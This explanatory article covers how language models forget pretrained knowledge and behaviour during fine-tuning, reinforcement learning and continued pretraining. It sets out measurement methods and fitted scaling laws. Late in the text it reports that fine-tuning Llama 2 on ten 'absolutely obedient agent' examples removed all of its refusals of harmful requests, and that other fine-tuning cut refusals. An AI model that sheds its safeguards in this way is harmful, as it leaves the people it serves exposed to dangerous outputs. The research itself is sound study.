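# How forgetting of pretrained knowledge and behavior scales with the amount of later training

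## What pretraining, later training and forgetting are

A large language model is a neural network that reads a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The first stage of training, pretraining, usually takes longest. In it, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large and varied collection of web pages, scientific papers, code and other writing. Later training adapts the model to something narrower, such as following instructions, writing software or working in another language. A model that has improved at code may then recall fewer historical facts than before, or may no longer respond with the same tone and caution. Researchers call these losses forgetting and have tried to work out how fast they grow as later training gets longer.

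### How training changes a model

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A model's billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the probability it gives each token. During pretraining, the model predicts each token of a real text from the tokens before it, and the loss measures how far off the prediction was. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss is −ln p, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0.69 nats for a probability of one half, 2.30 for one tenth and 0 for certainty. The pretraining loss is the average loss over text that the developers kept out of training. The exponential of that average, called perplexity, is easier to picture. An average loss of 2.30 nats means a perplexity of 10, roughly the uncertainty of choosing evenly among ten tokens.

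The training software works through the text in batches. After each batch it computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up. It then moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

One such update is called a step, and the learning rate sets its size. Real runs add refinements such as the Adam optimizer, which rescales the gradient for each weight. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, was pretrained for 450,000 steps. Each step used a batch of about 33.5 million tokens, for a total of 15.1 trillion, and the learning rate peaked at 0.00014.

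Nothing in the update rule preserves what the model learned from earlier batches. This does little harm during pretraining, because the text is mixed and every kind of material recurs, but much of that material no longer appears in later training.

### What comes after pretraining

Continued pretraining is the kind of later training closest to pretraining, since it is more next-token prediction on a large new corpus. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) used 1.269 trillion tokens of it to improve a model's Indian-language skills while trying to keep its English skills. Many developers also run a stage of this kind, called mid-training, on carefully chosen data before they train on specific tasks. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) places this stage between pretraining and task-specific training in the amount of compute used,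 and lists new domains and longer documents among the aims of mid-training.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of instructions and good responses. The objective is still to make the next token more probable, but only the response tokens count (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). The amount of data varies widely. K2-Horizon's largest model was fine-tuned on 330 billion tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) ran 260 steps on batches of 32 examples, each at most 512 tokens long. That is at most about 4.3 million tokens, an eighth of what K2-Horizon's largest model processed in a single pretraining step.

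Kalajdzievski also used the low-rank adapter (LoRA), a popular shortcut that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Suppose a layer's weights form a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + γBA, where B is a 4,096 × r matrix, A is an r × 4,096 matrix, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. With r = 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. W itself stays frozen, but the model's output depends on the sum, so an adapter can still cause forgetting.

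In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training material. It makes several attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and the update makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less probable. K2-Horizon's developers compared each attempt with the others at the same task by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. If 8 of 32 attempts succeed, each success has a weight of about +1.7 in the update and each failure about −0.6. When all the attempts score the same, the software discards the group.

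Reinforcement learning can pull a model a long way from where it started, so developers often add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the possible next tokens, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) × ln [P(token) / Q(token)]

Suppose the original model gave two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the trained model gives each of them 0.5. The divergence is 0.37 nats with the original model as P and 0.51 nats with the trained model as P, so the direction matters when comparing studies. The divergence is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities. K2-Horizon's developers used no penalty on this divergence.

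The stages of that one model give a sense of proportion:

| Stage of K2-Horizon's largest model | Tokens | Share of pretraining tokens | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15.1 trillion | 100% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mid-training | 1.9 trillion | 13% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, later 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning (search tasks) | about 0.8 billion | 0.005% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 330 billion | 2% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

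The reinforcement-learning figure is an estimate based on 40 steps of 2,048 attempts, each with nearly 10,000 generated tokens. It excludes the much larger volume of search results that the model read but did not train on. It also covers only one of the five specialist models whose weights the developers merged before the fine-tuning.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers knew that new training can erase what a network learned earlier decades before today's language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums that add one to a single digit, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it knew them all. They then trained it on the corresponding sums with two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that accuracy on the ones sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after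 ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. Accuracy fell at first even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, although both sets contained them.

People forget too, but more gradually. In an older experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal"), then slowly forgot these pairs as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a version of this task, it forgot almost all of the old pairs, though a network trained on both lists together learned both. They tried changing the number of units and the learning rate, training longer on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these changes helped enough. Network size, learning rate and the length of the original training are still among the main things researchers vary when they study forgetting in language models.

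Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that had to recognize items they had studied. Further learning could also make his networks worse at telling studied items from new ones.

Both papers traced forgetting to the way a neural network uses the same weights for many facts. This sharing lets the network generalize, but it also means that a change made for one fact disturbs the others. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its first input by weight a and its second by weight b, then adds the results. It has learned to answer 1 to the input (1, 1), using a = 1 and b = 0, and is now trained to answer 0 to the input (1, 0). Only a affects that answer, so training lowers a to 0 and leaves b unchanged. The network gets the new item right, but its answer to (1, 1) is now 0. Training on the two items together would have found a = 0 and b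 = 1, which gives the right answer to both.

Interference isn't always this bad. French describes work by McRae and Hetherington, who first trained networks on random samples from a highly regular domain. The networks then learned new items without catastrophic interference, presumably because those items resembled what they already knew. Pretraining on a huge text corpus looks like a much larger version of the same process, which is one reason to expect language models to forget less than the networks of 1989. Still, Kalajdzievski cites an experiment in which a language model's score on social-science questions fell from 36% to 26% after a series of fine-tuning tasks. It is also unclear whether size alone protects a network. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier results on that point as different, if not contradictory.

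A wrong answer after later training may not mean the knowledge is gone. Some of the early networks relearned their lost items very quickly, which suggests that much of the old learning was still in the weights.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a result from quantities such as the number of weights or tokens. Most scaling laws are power laws, y = a·xᵇ, sometimes with a constant added. Without the constant, multiplying x by a given factor multiplies y by the same factor wherever one starts on the curve. For instance, K2-Horizon's developers found in small experiments that the best learning rate is proportional to the number of weights to the power −½, so a model four times as large needs half the learning rate.

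In a made-up example, forgetting follows a power law with exponent ½, and a billion tokens of later training raise the pretraining loss by 0.01 nats. A hundred billion tokens would then raise it by 0.1 nats, and ten trillion by 1 nat, which multiplies perplexity by 2.7. The loss keeps rising, but each further nat takes more tokens than the last, and there is no point on the curve where the old behavior ends.

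Such laws are useful because they let researchers forecast large runs from small ones. Kalajdzievski notes that OpenAI used them to predict the performance of GPT-4 by extrapolating to 1,000 times the computing power of its smaller runs. That success was in pretraining, so it doesn't show whether a law for forgetting can be extrapolated as far.

### The question

Later training still uses far fewer tokens than pretraining in a model like K2-Horizon's largest, but its share seems to be growing. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) puts the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models at $2.6 million. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that when a computing budget is divided between the two stages, the best share for pretraining falls as the budget grows. Would behavior learned in pretraining survive if later training grew to a similar size?

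The token ratio is the number of later-training tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens. The simplest possibility is that the earlier behavior is gone once this ratio passes some fixed value, the overwriting ratio. If that value were 1, K2-Horizon's largest model would reach it after another 15.1 trillion tokens.

It may not be that simple. A power law has no threshold of its own, so a cut-off would have to come from a break in the curve or from someone's decision about how much loss is too much. Token counts are also hard to compare across stages. The peak learning rates in K2-Horizon's reinforcement learning were 14 to 70 times lower than in pretraining, so a step there probably changes the weights much less. Computing time gives another ratio. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, extended one reinforcement-learning run by 21 days on 224 processors, which works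 out at about 12% of the processor time used for the main pretraining run. But much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating and scoring attempts, which doesn't change the weights.

How much a model forgets during later training matters to an argument about the values of future AI systems. Some people hope that a model that begins by imitating human writing will pick up roughly human dispositions and keep them. A commenter on the essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* says an optimist would argue that such systems might have humanlike goals even as they approach superintelligence. The commenter also points out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of training. In a related view, Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* accepts that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal, but argues that this is a misleading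 guide to the systems developers are building.

Some evidence suggests that dispositions from early training can last. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) question the common assumption that pretraining produces a fairly neutral base whose values come from later stages. They added more favorable material about AI systems during mid-training, which led to more aligned behavior. According to their summary, the improvement persisted through later training on more than four million examples. This is encouraging for optimists, but that later training was still much smaller in scale than pretraining.

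Even if the dispositions a model learned from human text survive later training, they might not be enough to keep a superintelligent model safe. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that no training text contains an example of a superintelligent AI, so a model that reached that level through reinforcement learning would have to extrapolate how its humanlike character behaves there, and could extrapolate badly. If later training overwrites those dispositions, the optimists' argument fails even without this objection.

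## Ways to measure forgetting and why they disagree

Researchers measure forgetting in four main ways, and these can give very different results for the same model. After later training, a model may score almost as well on a test as it did before, yet answer a third of the questions differently. Or it may appear to have lost a behavior that returns after training on ten examples. So any estimate of how much later training it takes to overwrite what a model learned first depends on which measure researchers use.

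### Four measures

The most direct measure is the rise in pretraining loss. Researchers run the original model and the later one on the same held-out text and subtract the original's average loss from the later model's. This requires no test questions, covers everything in the text at once and changes smoothly during training, which makes it easy to fit a curve. But improvements on some tokens can cancel out losses on others. If the probability of one token rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while another's falls from 0.5 to 0.28, the average loss stays almost the same. Forgetting a single fact also has little effect on the average. If a fact determines one token in a million, and the model forgets it so completely that the token's probability drops from 1 to 0.001, the average loss rises by only 0.000007 nats.

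The loss can also rise without much change in what the model writes. If the probability of the right token falls from 0.9 to 0.6 throughout a text, the loss rises by 0.41 nats and perplexity by 50%, but the right token is still the most probable at every position.

Researchers can measure forgetting by comparing a model's predictions with the original model's predictions instead of with real text. Kalajdzievski used cross-entropy, the usual loss, but with the token the original model predicts as the target instead of the next token in the text. KL divergence is similar but compares the two models' full sets of probabilities. It is zero before further training, while cross-entropy isn't, because the original model isn't certain of its own predictions. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls these distance metrics, as opposed to capability metrics such as accuracy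 and perplexity.

Kalajdzievski gives three reasons to measure the distance between the original and later models' predictions instead of the rise in loss. If the original model was poor at predicting the evaluation text, it had little to forget, and both models will have a high loss. If later training improves predictions on part of the text, those gains can hide forgetting elsewhere. And if the original model gave the real next token a low probability, that probability may barely move even when the model's top prediction changes. However, measuring distance counts every change as forgetting, including the correction of a mistake. If the original model's probabilities matched the text exactly, the average rise in loss would equal the KL divergence, so the choice of measure wouldn't matter.

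A divergence in nats is also hard to translate into behavior. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies and counted how often a copy's most probable next token differed from the original's. The share of changed tokens grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, but the multiplier varied fourfold across models and texts. A divergence of 0.01 nats therefore corresponds to 1.3% of tokens changing in one case and 5.7% in another. Total variation predicted the share much better, with a median ratio of 1.05 between the share of changed tokens and the total variation. This measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so a shift from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.4. Further training may push a model in a more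 consistent direction than compression does, so this ratio might not hold for forgetting. Comparing KL figures from different texts seems unwise for both compression and further training.

The classical measure is the change in a model's average score on benchmarks. In a recent example, *InstructReplay* (2026) uses five, which cover following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding, and defines forgetting as

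F = ⅕ × Σ max(0, score before − score after)

It also gives the largest single decline. Because gains count as zero, a better mathematics score can't offset lost general knowledge, although gains and losses within one benchmark still cancel. However, counting chance declines but not chance gains tends to make a model show some forgetting even when its abilities haven't changed.

The most detailed measure compares answers question by question. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue for it because pieces of knowledge aren't interchangeable. For example, knowing one U.S. president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They compared a general 7-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5, with a version its developers had trained further on code. The fall in average scores suggested little forgetting, while the question-by-question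 count showed a moderate amount.

### How a stable score can hide change

A small change in average accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat, a conversational model from Meta, for 200 steps on 6,400 examples from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Accuracy on the harder part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the original on just 67.2% of the questions.

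The 32.8% of answers that changed include some that went from right to wrong, some from wrong to right, and some from one wrong option to another, so the figure doesn't mean that the model forgot a third of what it knew. Given the two accuracy scores, the share of all answers that went from right to wrong could be between 2.1% and about 17.5%.

Some answers also change very easily. Dutta and colleagues studied quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits by rounding them. Rounding adds no new knowledge, yet it changed a surprising number of Llama 2 7B chat's answers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the share of answers that switched between right and wrong. MMLU is a broad exam-style benchmark.

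| Rounding method | ARC accuracy | ARC answers gained or lost | MMLU accuracy | MMLU answers gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit weights | 0.0 | 0.5% | +0.1 | 0.6% |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.3 | 4.0% | −0.3 | 4.2% |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | +0.7 | 9.2% | −1.5 | 10.7% |

Changes from one wrong answer to another would add about 40% to these figures, bringing the total for 4-bit rounding to roughly 13% of ARC answers. Kalajdzievski's 32.8% is well above that, so most of it probably reflects a real effect of the training. The comparison is rough because the two studies tested the model differently. The model scored only 44.3% on ARC before any rounding in the tests by Dutta and colleagues.

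Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though every change to a right answer is a loss and only one of the three alternatives to a wrong answer on a four-option question is correct. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. On MMLU this gap averaged 0.72 when Llama 2 7B chat was right and 0.49 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. The 4-bit rounding changed 12.8% of the right answers and 19.9% of the wrong ones, and somewhat more than a third of the changed wrong answers became correct. If fine-tuning disturbs uncertain answers in a similar way, average scores could stay stable even while many individual answers change.

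The choice of baseline matters for values and caution as well as for facts. Kalajdzievski read the responses of three models to 50 harmful requests. The original model refused 32, a version fine-tuned on news articles refused 24, and one fine-tuned on OpenOrca refused 16. Neither fine-tuned model refused anything the original had accepted. Refusals fell by 16 and 32 percentage points as a share of all 50 requests, but by 25% and 50% relative to the number the original refused.

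### Counting lost answers

Harmon and colleagues define forgetting, F, and backward transfer, BT, on a test of N questions as

F = (answers right before and wrong after) / N

BT = (answers wrong before and right after) / N

The change in accuracy is BT − F. If a model starts with 50 right answers out of 100, then loses 10 of them and gains 8 others, its accuracy falls by 2 points, but F is 10% because it divides the losses by all 100 answers. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) divides the losses by the number of answers that were right at the start, which would make forgetting 20%. Both definitions are reasonable, but they measure different things and are easy to confuse.

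Some right answers on a multiple-choice test are lucky guesses, which may turn into wrong answers without any loss of knowledge. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. There is then one lucky guess for every k − 1 unlucky ones, so a model with accuracy a gets a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all the questions right by luck. Multiplying this by the error rate after training gives the forgetting to expect from chance:

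F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

They subtract this amount from F and set any negative result to zero. The same amount comes off BT.

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and no answer goes from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is 10 points. Lucky guesses before training make up 20%/3, or 6.7%, of all the questions. Multiplying that by the 30% error rate after training gives a correction of 2 points, which leaves 8 points of forgetting. Harmon and colleagues state about 6% for this example, but that doesn't follow from their formula. The same drop in accuracy can also come from more forgetting. If 5% of the answers had gone from wrong to right, raw forgetting would be 15 points and the corrected figure 13.

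They also calculate a ceiling on forgetting, which is the share of answers the model knew before training, excluding correct guesses. This share is (k × a_before − 1)/(k − 1), or 73.3% in this example.

The correction for guessing may be too small because it treats lucky guesses as no more likely to go wrong later than any other answer. A model still won't know many of the answers it had to guess before, and a new guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time. Suppose a model scores 80% on a test, then retakes it with no training in between. On the assumptions above, it doesn't know 26.7% of the answers. If it guesses afresh each time, 26.7% × ¼ × ¾, or 5% of all answers, will go from right to wrong. The formula multiplies the share of lucky guesses (6.7%) by the error rate (20%), which removes only 1.3%, so the unchanged model would seem to have forgotten 3.7% of the test.

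The error can also go the other way. A model may tend to pick the same option whenever it doesn't know the answer, so its lucky guesses stay correct. The formula then subtracts real losses.

Random sampling adds to the problem. Harmon and colleagues let each model reason before answering and sampled its output at temperature 0.6. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. Near 0 the model always picks its most probable token, and at 1 it samples according to its unmodified probabilities. A model that gets a question right in 80% of attempts has a 16% chance of being right in one run and wrong in the next. This inflates both measured forgetting and measured backward transfer. Sampling can also hide a decline, because a model whose success rate on a question has fallen from 90% to 60% still has a 54% chance of being right both before and after training.

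A simple check would be to test the original model twice and count the answers that change. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a similar check for compressed models, in which Blagojevich and Sunderland count only the changes beyond those caused by restarting the model, batching the questions differently or switching the software that runs it. Without such a baseline, a few points of question-by-question forgetting could be noise.

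### Erased or only out of reach

A wrong answer shows only that a model failed to answer a particular prompt correctly. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge that the prompt didn't bring out.

Sometimes a model appears to forget only because of the format of its prompts or answers. Models specialized for code or mathematics seemed to forget a lot when they were given the same style of prompt as a chat model. Much of this apparent loss came from models that answered ordinary questions by writing code, where the scoring software might miss the answer. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt removed a large part of the loss. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for Greek, a bug put a stray marker in front of one model's correct answers, and the automated judge marked them wrong. Fixing the bug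 turned an apparent loss into a gain. The researchers conclude that almost nothing the fine-tuned models seemed to forget was truly forgotten.

In other cases, the model may misread what the user is asking for. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed that a language model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning skews this inference toward the tasks in the new data. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) summarize evidence that the old behavior came back when prompts were less like the fine-tuning data. They also describe work by Sun and colleagues, who restored lost performance by adding part of a line of reasoning, or even a meaningless string, to the prompt. This recovery is good evidence against erasure because the weights stay the same, especially when the added text is a meaningless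 string, which can't give away the answer as part of a line of reasoning might.

Another test is to retrain the model briefly, though this needs careful design to ensure the model isn't just learning the material again. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays, universities and employers. They taught it to answer questions about these people, then trained it on 20,000 new ones. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

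Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model for one pass on the questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The people were invented, and one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so correct answers on the test half had to come from facts still stored in the weights. Accuracy was close to 100% for a model taken from the first 150 steps and 96% for one taken from the end of training, so almost all the facts had survived. One reason may be that the learning rate was 200 times lower in fine-tuning than in pretraining, although Zheng and colleagues also report what they call "spurious forgetting" at other learning rates.

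Their safety result is harder to interpret. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on ten examples that cast it as an absolutely obedient agent, and its score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten different harmful requests, paired with refusals the original model had written, brought the score back to about 99%. The tendency to refuse may have survived the first fine-tuning. But refusals are much the same whatever the request, so ten examples might be enough to teach a model to refuse from scratch. Ruling this out would require giving the same ten examples to a model that had never learned to refuse.

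Lost facts can even return without a special prompt or retraining on them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose hometowns, employers and other details came from separate lists. They then trained it on new people whose details came only from B's lists. Recall of group A collapsed early on, partly recovered although none of those people reappeared in training, and then declined slowly. A single test could have led to very different conclusions depending on when it was run.

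Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a change that affects all the old facts together, pushing the model toward answers from the new list. The slow decline comes from separate changes to individual facts, and they regard only this decline as real erosion. They found signs of the same mechanism in OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. After fine-tuning it on new facts, they removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts that the model had stopped recalling, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. When the new facts were about real products, recall of the old facts never came back by itself, but removing the strongest direction still restored most of them.

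These tests can show that a model has retained something, but they can't prove that it has been erased, because a better prompt or a different intervention might still bring it out.

### When loss and behavior part ways

O'Neill and colleagues found a case in which behavior collapsed while most of a gain in probability survived. They taught a small model, Qwen3-4B, twenty invented facts one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one version, the training for each fact repeated the same sentence in two formats. After the last fact, the model answered only 1% of the questions about the first nineteen correctly.

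To see whether anything remained, the researchers measured the log-probability that the model gave to a plain statement of each fact. In 54 cases the model failed every question about a fact, but the median statement still kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned the fact, so loss showed much less forgetting than the questions did. About 69% of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a fact that the model had learned later.

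The researchers interpret this result cautiously because they tested only one statement per fact and didn't show that anyone could recover the answers. The model may also have deteriorated in general. Even in a gentler version of the experiment, which used varied examples of each fact, its score on 100 unrelated problems fell from 81% to 62%. Facts that a model learns in a few fine-tuning steps may also be more fragile than those it saw many times in pretraining.

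Dutta and colleagues construct a more extreme example by adding random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama 2 13B chat. Its perplexity stays at 5.70 however much noise they add, while the share of real next tokens that match its top choice falls from 61% to 22%. This overstates the problem, because perplexity would also rise if they rescaled the noisy probabilities to add up to one.

Conversely, loss on old material can rise sharply while much of the underlying ability survives. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial language in which several interchangeable rules could produce each part of a sequence. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only half of the rules. The omitted rules' share of the models' output soon fell from one half to nearly zero, and the loss on text made entirely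 with those rules rose just as quickly.

Although the models no longer used the dropped rules in what they wrote, they could still use one that appeared earlier in a sequence to predict what came next almost as well as possible. They also represented dropped rules internally in nearly the same way as the rules that had remained in use. The ability to predict from dropped rules faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

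Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model they pretrained on English and French and then trained on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100. If they reintroduced French before about step 100, the model recovered it immediately, but after that it relearned French much less well. The result also held for English and Turkish, which have less in common. In tests of formatting habits with two larger coding models (0.5 and 1.5 billion weights), the gap appeared only in some cases.

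If large models behave in the same way, suppressing a behavior could take far less training than erasing it. An overwriting ratio estimated from a model's outputs would then be much lower than the ratio needed to erase the knowledge it retains.

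## Fitted laws for forgetting during fine-tuning

Two studies give detailed formulas for how much a language model forgets during fine-tuning. Kalajdzievski's formula covers one 7-billion-parameter model and depends on the number of training steps and the size of the adapter. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Béthune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) covers five smaller models, and its formula depends on model size, the amount of new text and the share of pretraining text mixed into it. Forgetting rises ever more slowly with the number of steps in Kalajdzievski's formula and with the amount of new text in the other. Neither formula predicts a sudden loss of old knowledge, but Kalajdzievski's levels off at a maximum while the other keeps rising, so they would give very different forecasts for fine-tuning on very large datasets.

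### Forgetting rises as fine-tuning loss falls

Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat with LoRA adapters of rank 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256. The rank sets the number of trainable parameters, which ranged from about 20 million at rank 8 to about 640 million at rank 256. Each run lasted 260 steps, but the analysis leaves out the first 50, when training was still warming up. Some runs used instructions and answers from OpenOrca, and others used 100 news articles from September 2023, which were too recent for the model to have seen. Kalajdzievski measured forgetting as the cross-entropy between the original model's predictions and the fine-tuned model's on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

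On both datasets, the amount forgotten depended mainly on how well the model had learned the new material. The relationship was close to a straight line:

forgetting = s − c × fine-tuning loss

Fine-tuning loss is the average next-token loss on the new material. The table gives the fitted constants and R², the share of the variation in the measurements that a formula accounts for. The last two columns are for a second formula, a power law explained below.

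| New material | c | s | R² of the line | R² of the power law | Ceiling of the power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOrca | 1.7334 | 2.0481 | 0.945 | 0.960 | 0.99 nats |
| News | 1.0615 | 3.1285 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 1.08 nats |

On the fitted line for OpenOrca, forgetting rises from 0.71 to 0.87 as the fine-tuning loss falls from 0.77 to 0.68 nats. Part of that 0.71 was there before any fine-tuning, because forgetting is measured as a cross-entropy, which doesn't start from zero. Small and large adapters that reached the same fine-tuning loss showed about the same amount of forgetting, even if one took more steps to get there. Kalajdzievski concludes that a developer who wants a given level of performance on the new material can't avoid forgetting by stopping early or by tuning fewer parameters.

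### Steps and tuned parameters

Pretraining loss follows a power law in model size and training steps, so Kalajdzievski expected fine-tuning loss to follow one too. If P is the number of adjustable numbers and T is the number of steps, the formula is

fine-tuning loss = k × [(a/P)^α + (b/T)^β]^ρ + floor

The floor is the loss that no amount of fine-tuning would remove. As P and T grow, the bracket shrinks and the loss approaches the floor. This fitted the fine-tuning loss very well, with an R² above 0.995 on both datasets. Substituting it into the straight-line formula, and refitting a, b, α and β, gives a power law for forgetting. For OpenOrca it is

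forgetting = 0.986 − 0.0035 × [(388,000/P)^0.0351 + (23.6/T)^0.1468]^7.69

For an adapter of rank 8, the formula gives 0.71 nats of forgetting after 50 steps and 0.87 after 260. Extending it to 2,600 steps gives only 0.95. The size of the adapter matters less than the number of steps. At 260 steps, raising the rank from 8 to 256 multiplies the number of trainable parameters by 32 but increases forgetting only from 0.87 to 0.92 nats.

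The ceiling of about 1 nat is low. A model that gave equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would score 10.4 nats on the same measure, so the formula can't describe a near-complete loss of the old predictions. The ceiling is low because forgetting in Kalajdzievski's formula stops rising when the fine-tuning loss reaches its floor, and because the study deliberately covers only training before overfitting, the point at which a model starts to memorize its examples and gets worse on new ones. A model could presumably keep drifting from its old predictions after it had nothing useful left to learn.

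The News results should also be read with some caution. A run of 260 steps requires 8,320 examples, or about 83 from each of the 100 articles. Kalajdzievski describes the examples as unique, but they must have been very short or have overlapped.

### Where the straight line breaks down

Kalajdzievski also tested the OpenOrca formulas on kinds of fine-tuning not used in the fit. These included training all the weights, training only the top three layers, using adapters of rank 1,000 and 2,500, and using IA3, a method that trains only 1.1 million parameters. The power law predicted forgetting much better (R² of 0.871) than the straight line (R² of 0.185), which underestimated forgetting for IA3 and for training the top three layers. Two models can therefore reach the same fine-tuning loss but forget different amounts, depending on which weights the training changed.

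The relationship between fine-tuning loss and forgetting can also change with the learning rate. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on English and then trained them on Spanish until they all reached the same Spanish loss. Models trained at a lower learning rate forgot less English, as did those trained with replayed old text, so forgetting did not depend only on fine-tuning loss. Kalajdzievski's line therefore seems to describe one training recipe, and a developer who changes the recipe may get the same learning with less forgetting.

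How adapters such as LoRA compare with full fine-tuning also depends on the training setup. In Kalajdzievski's tests, full fine-tuning and an adapter of rank 2,500 gave very similar results. When Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-weight model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning when each method uses the learning rate that gives its best mathematics score. But at smaller learning rates, full fine-tuning tends to learn more and forget less.

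### A law for model size, new text and replay

Béthune and colleagues varied model size, pretraining five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on web text. They aimed for 100 tokens per weight, though the published figures range from 79 to 124. They then fine-tuned all the weights on text from 12 domains, including arXiv papers, GitHub code, Wikipedia and old books. For each domain, they used datasets of 300,000, 900,000, 3 million, 9 million and 30 million tokens, and mixed in pretraining text as 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the training data. This came to 1,500 runs, or 125 per domain.

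Each run lasted 12,000 steps, long enough to go through the new text many times. The loss on held-out text from the domain fell at first, then rose as the model began to memorize its training set. The researchers measured forgetting at the lowest point of this U-shaped curve, where a developer would normally stop. Their formula for that point is

pretraining loss after = pretraining loss before + A × D^β / [(1 + B × p) × N]^α + E

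Here D is the number of unique tokens in the new dataset, N is the number of weights in the model, and p is the share of old text in the mix (0.01 for 1%). The other letters are constants fitted separately for each domain.

The exponent β sets how fast forgetting rises with the amount of new text. With a larger dataset, the model takes more steps to reach the bottom of the U, so it has more time to drift from its original weights. Across the domains, β ranges from 0.10 for Wikipedia to 0.48 for PG19, a collection of old books. Ten times as much new text therefore multiplies the middle term by 1.3 for Wikipedia and by 3.0 for PG19.

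The exponent α sets how fast forgetting falls as models get larger. It runs from 0.32 for OpenWebText2 (web pages) to 0.81 for PG19, so making a model ten times as large divides the middle term by between 2.1 and 6.5. The coefficient A sets the overall scale, but its values can't be compared across domains because they depend on the two exponents.

B measures the benefit of replay. In the formula, replaying a share p of old text has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 1 + B × p times larger. To motivate the formula, Béthune and colleagues imagine that a fraction p of the weights is reserved for the old material, and that each of these weights is B times as efficient because pretraining has already prepared it. They didn't look for such a division inside the models. E is a fixed rise of 0.05 or 0.06 nats that appears regardless of the model or dataset.

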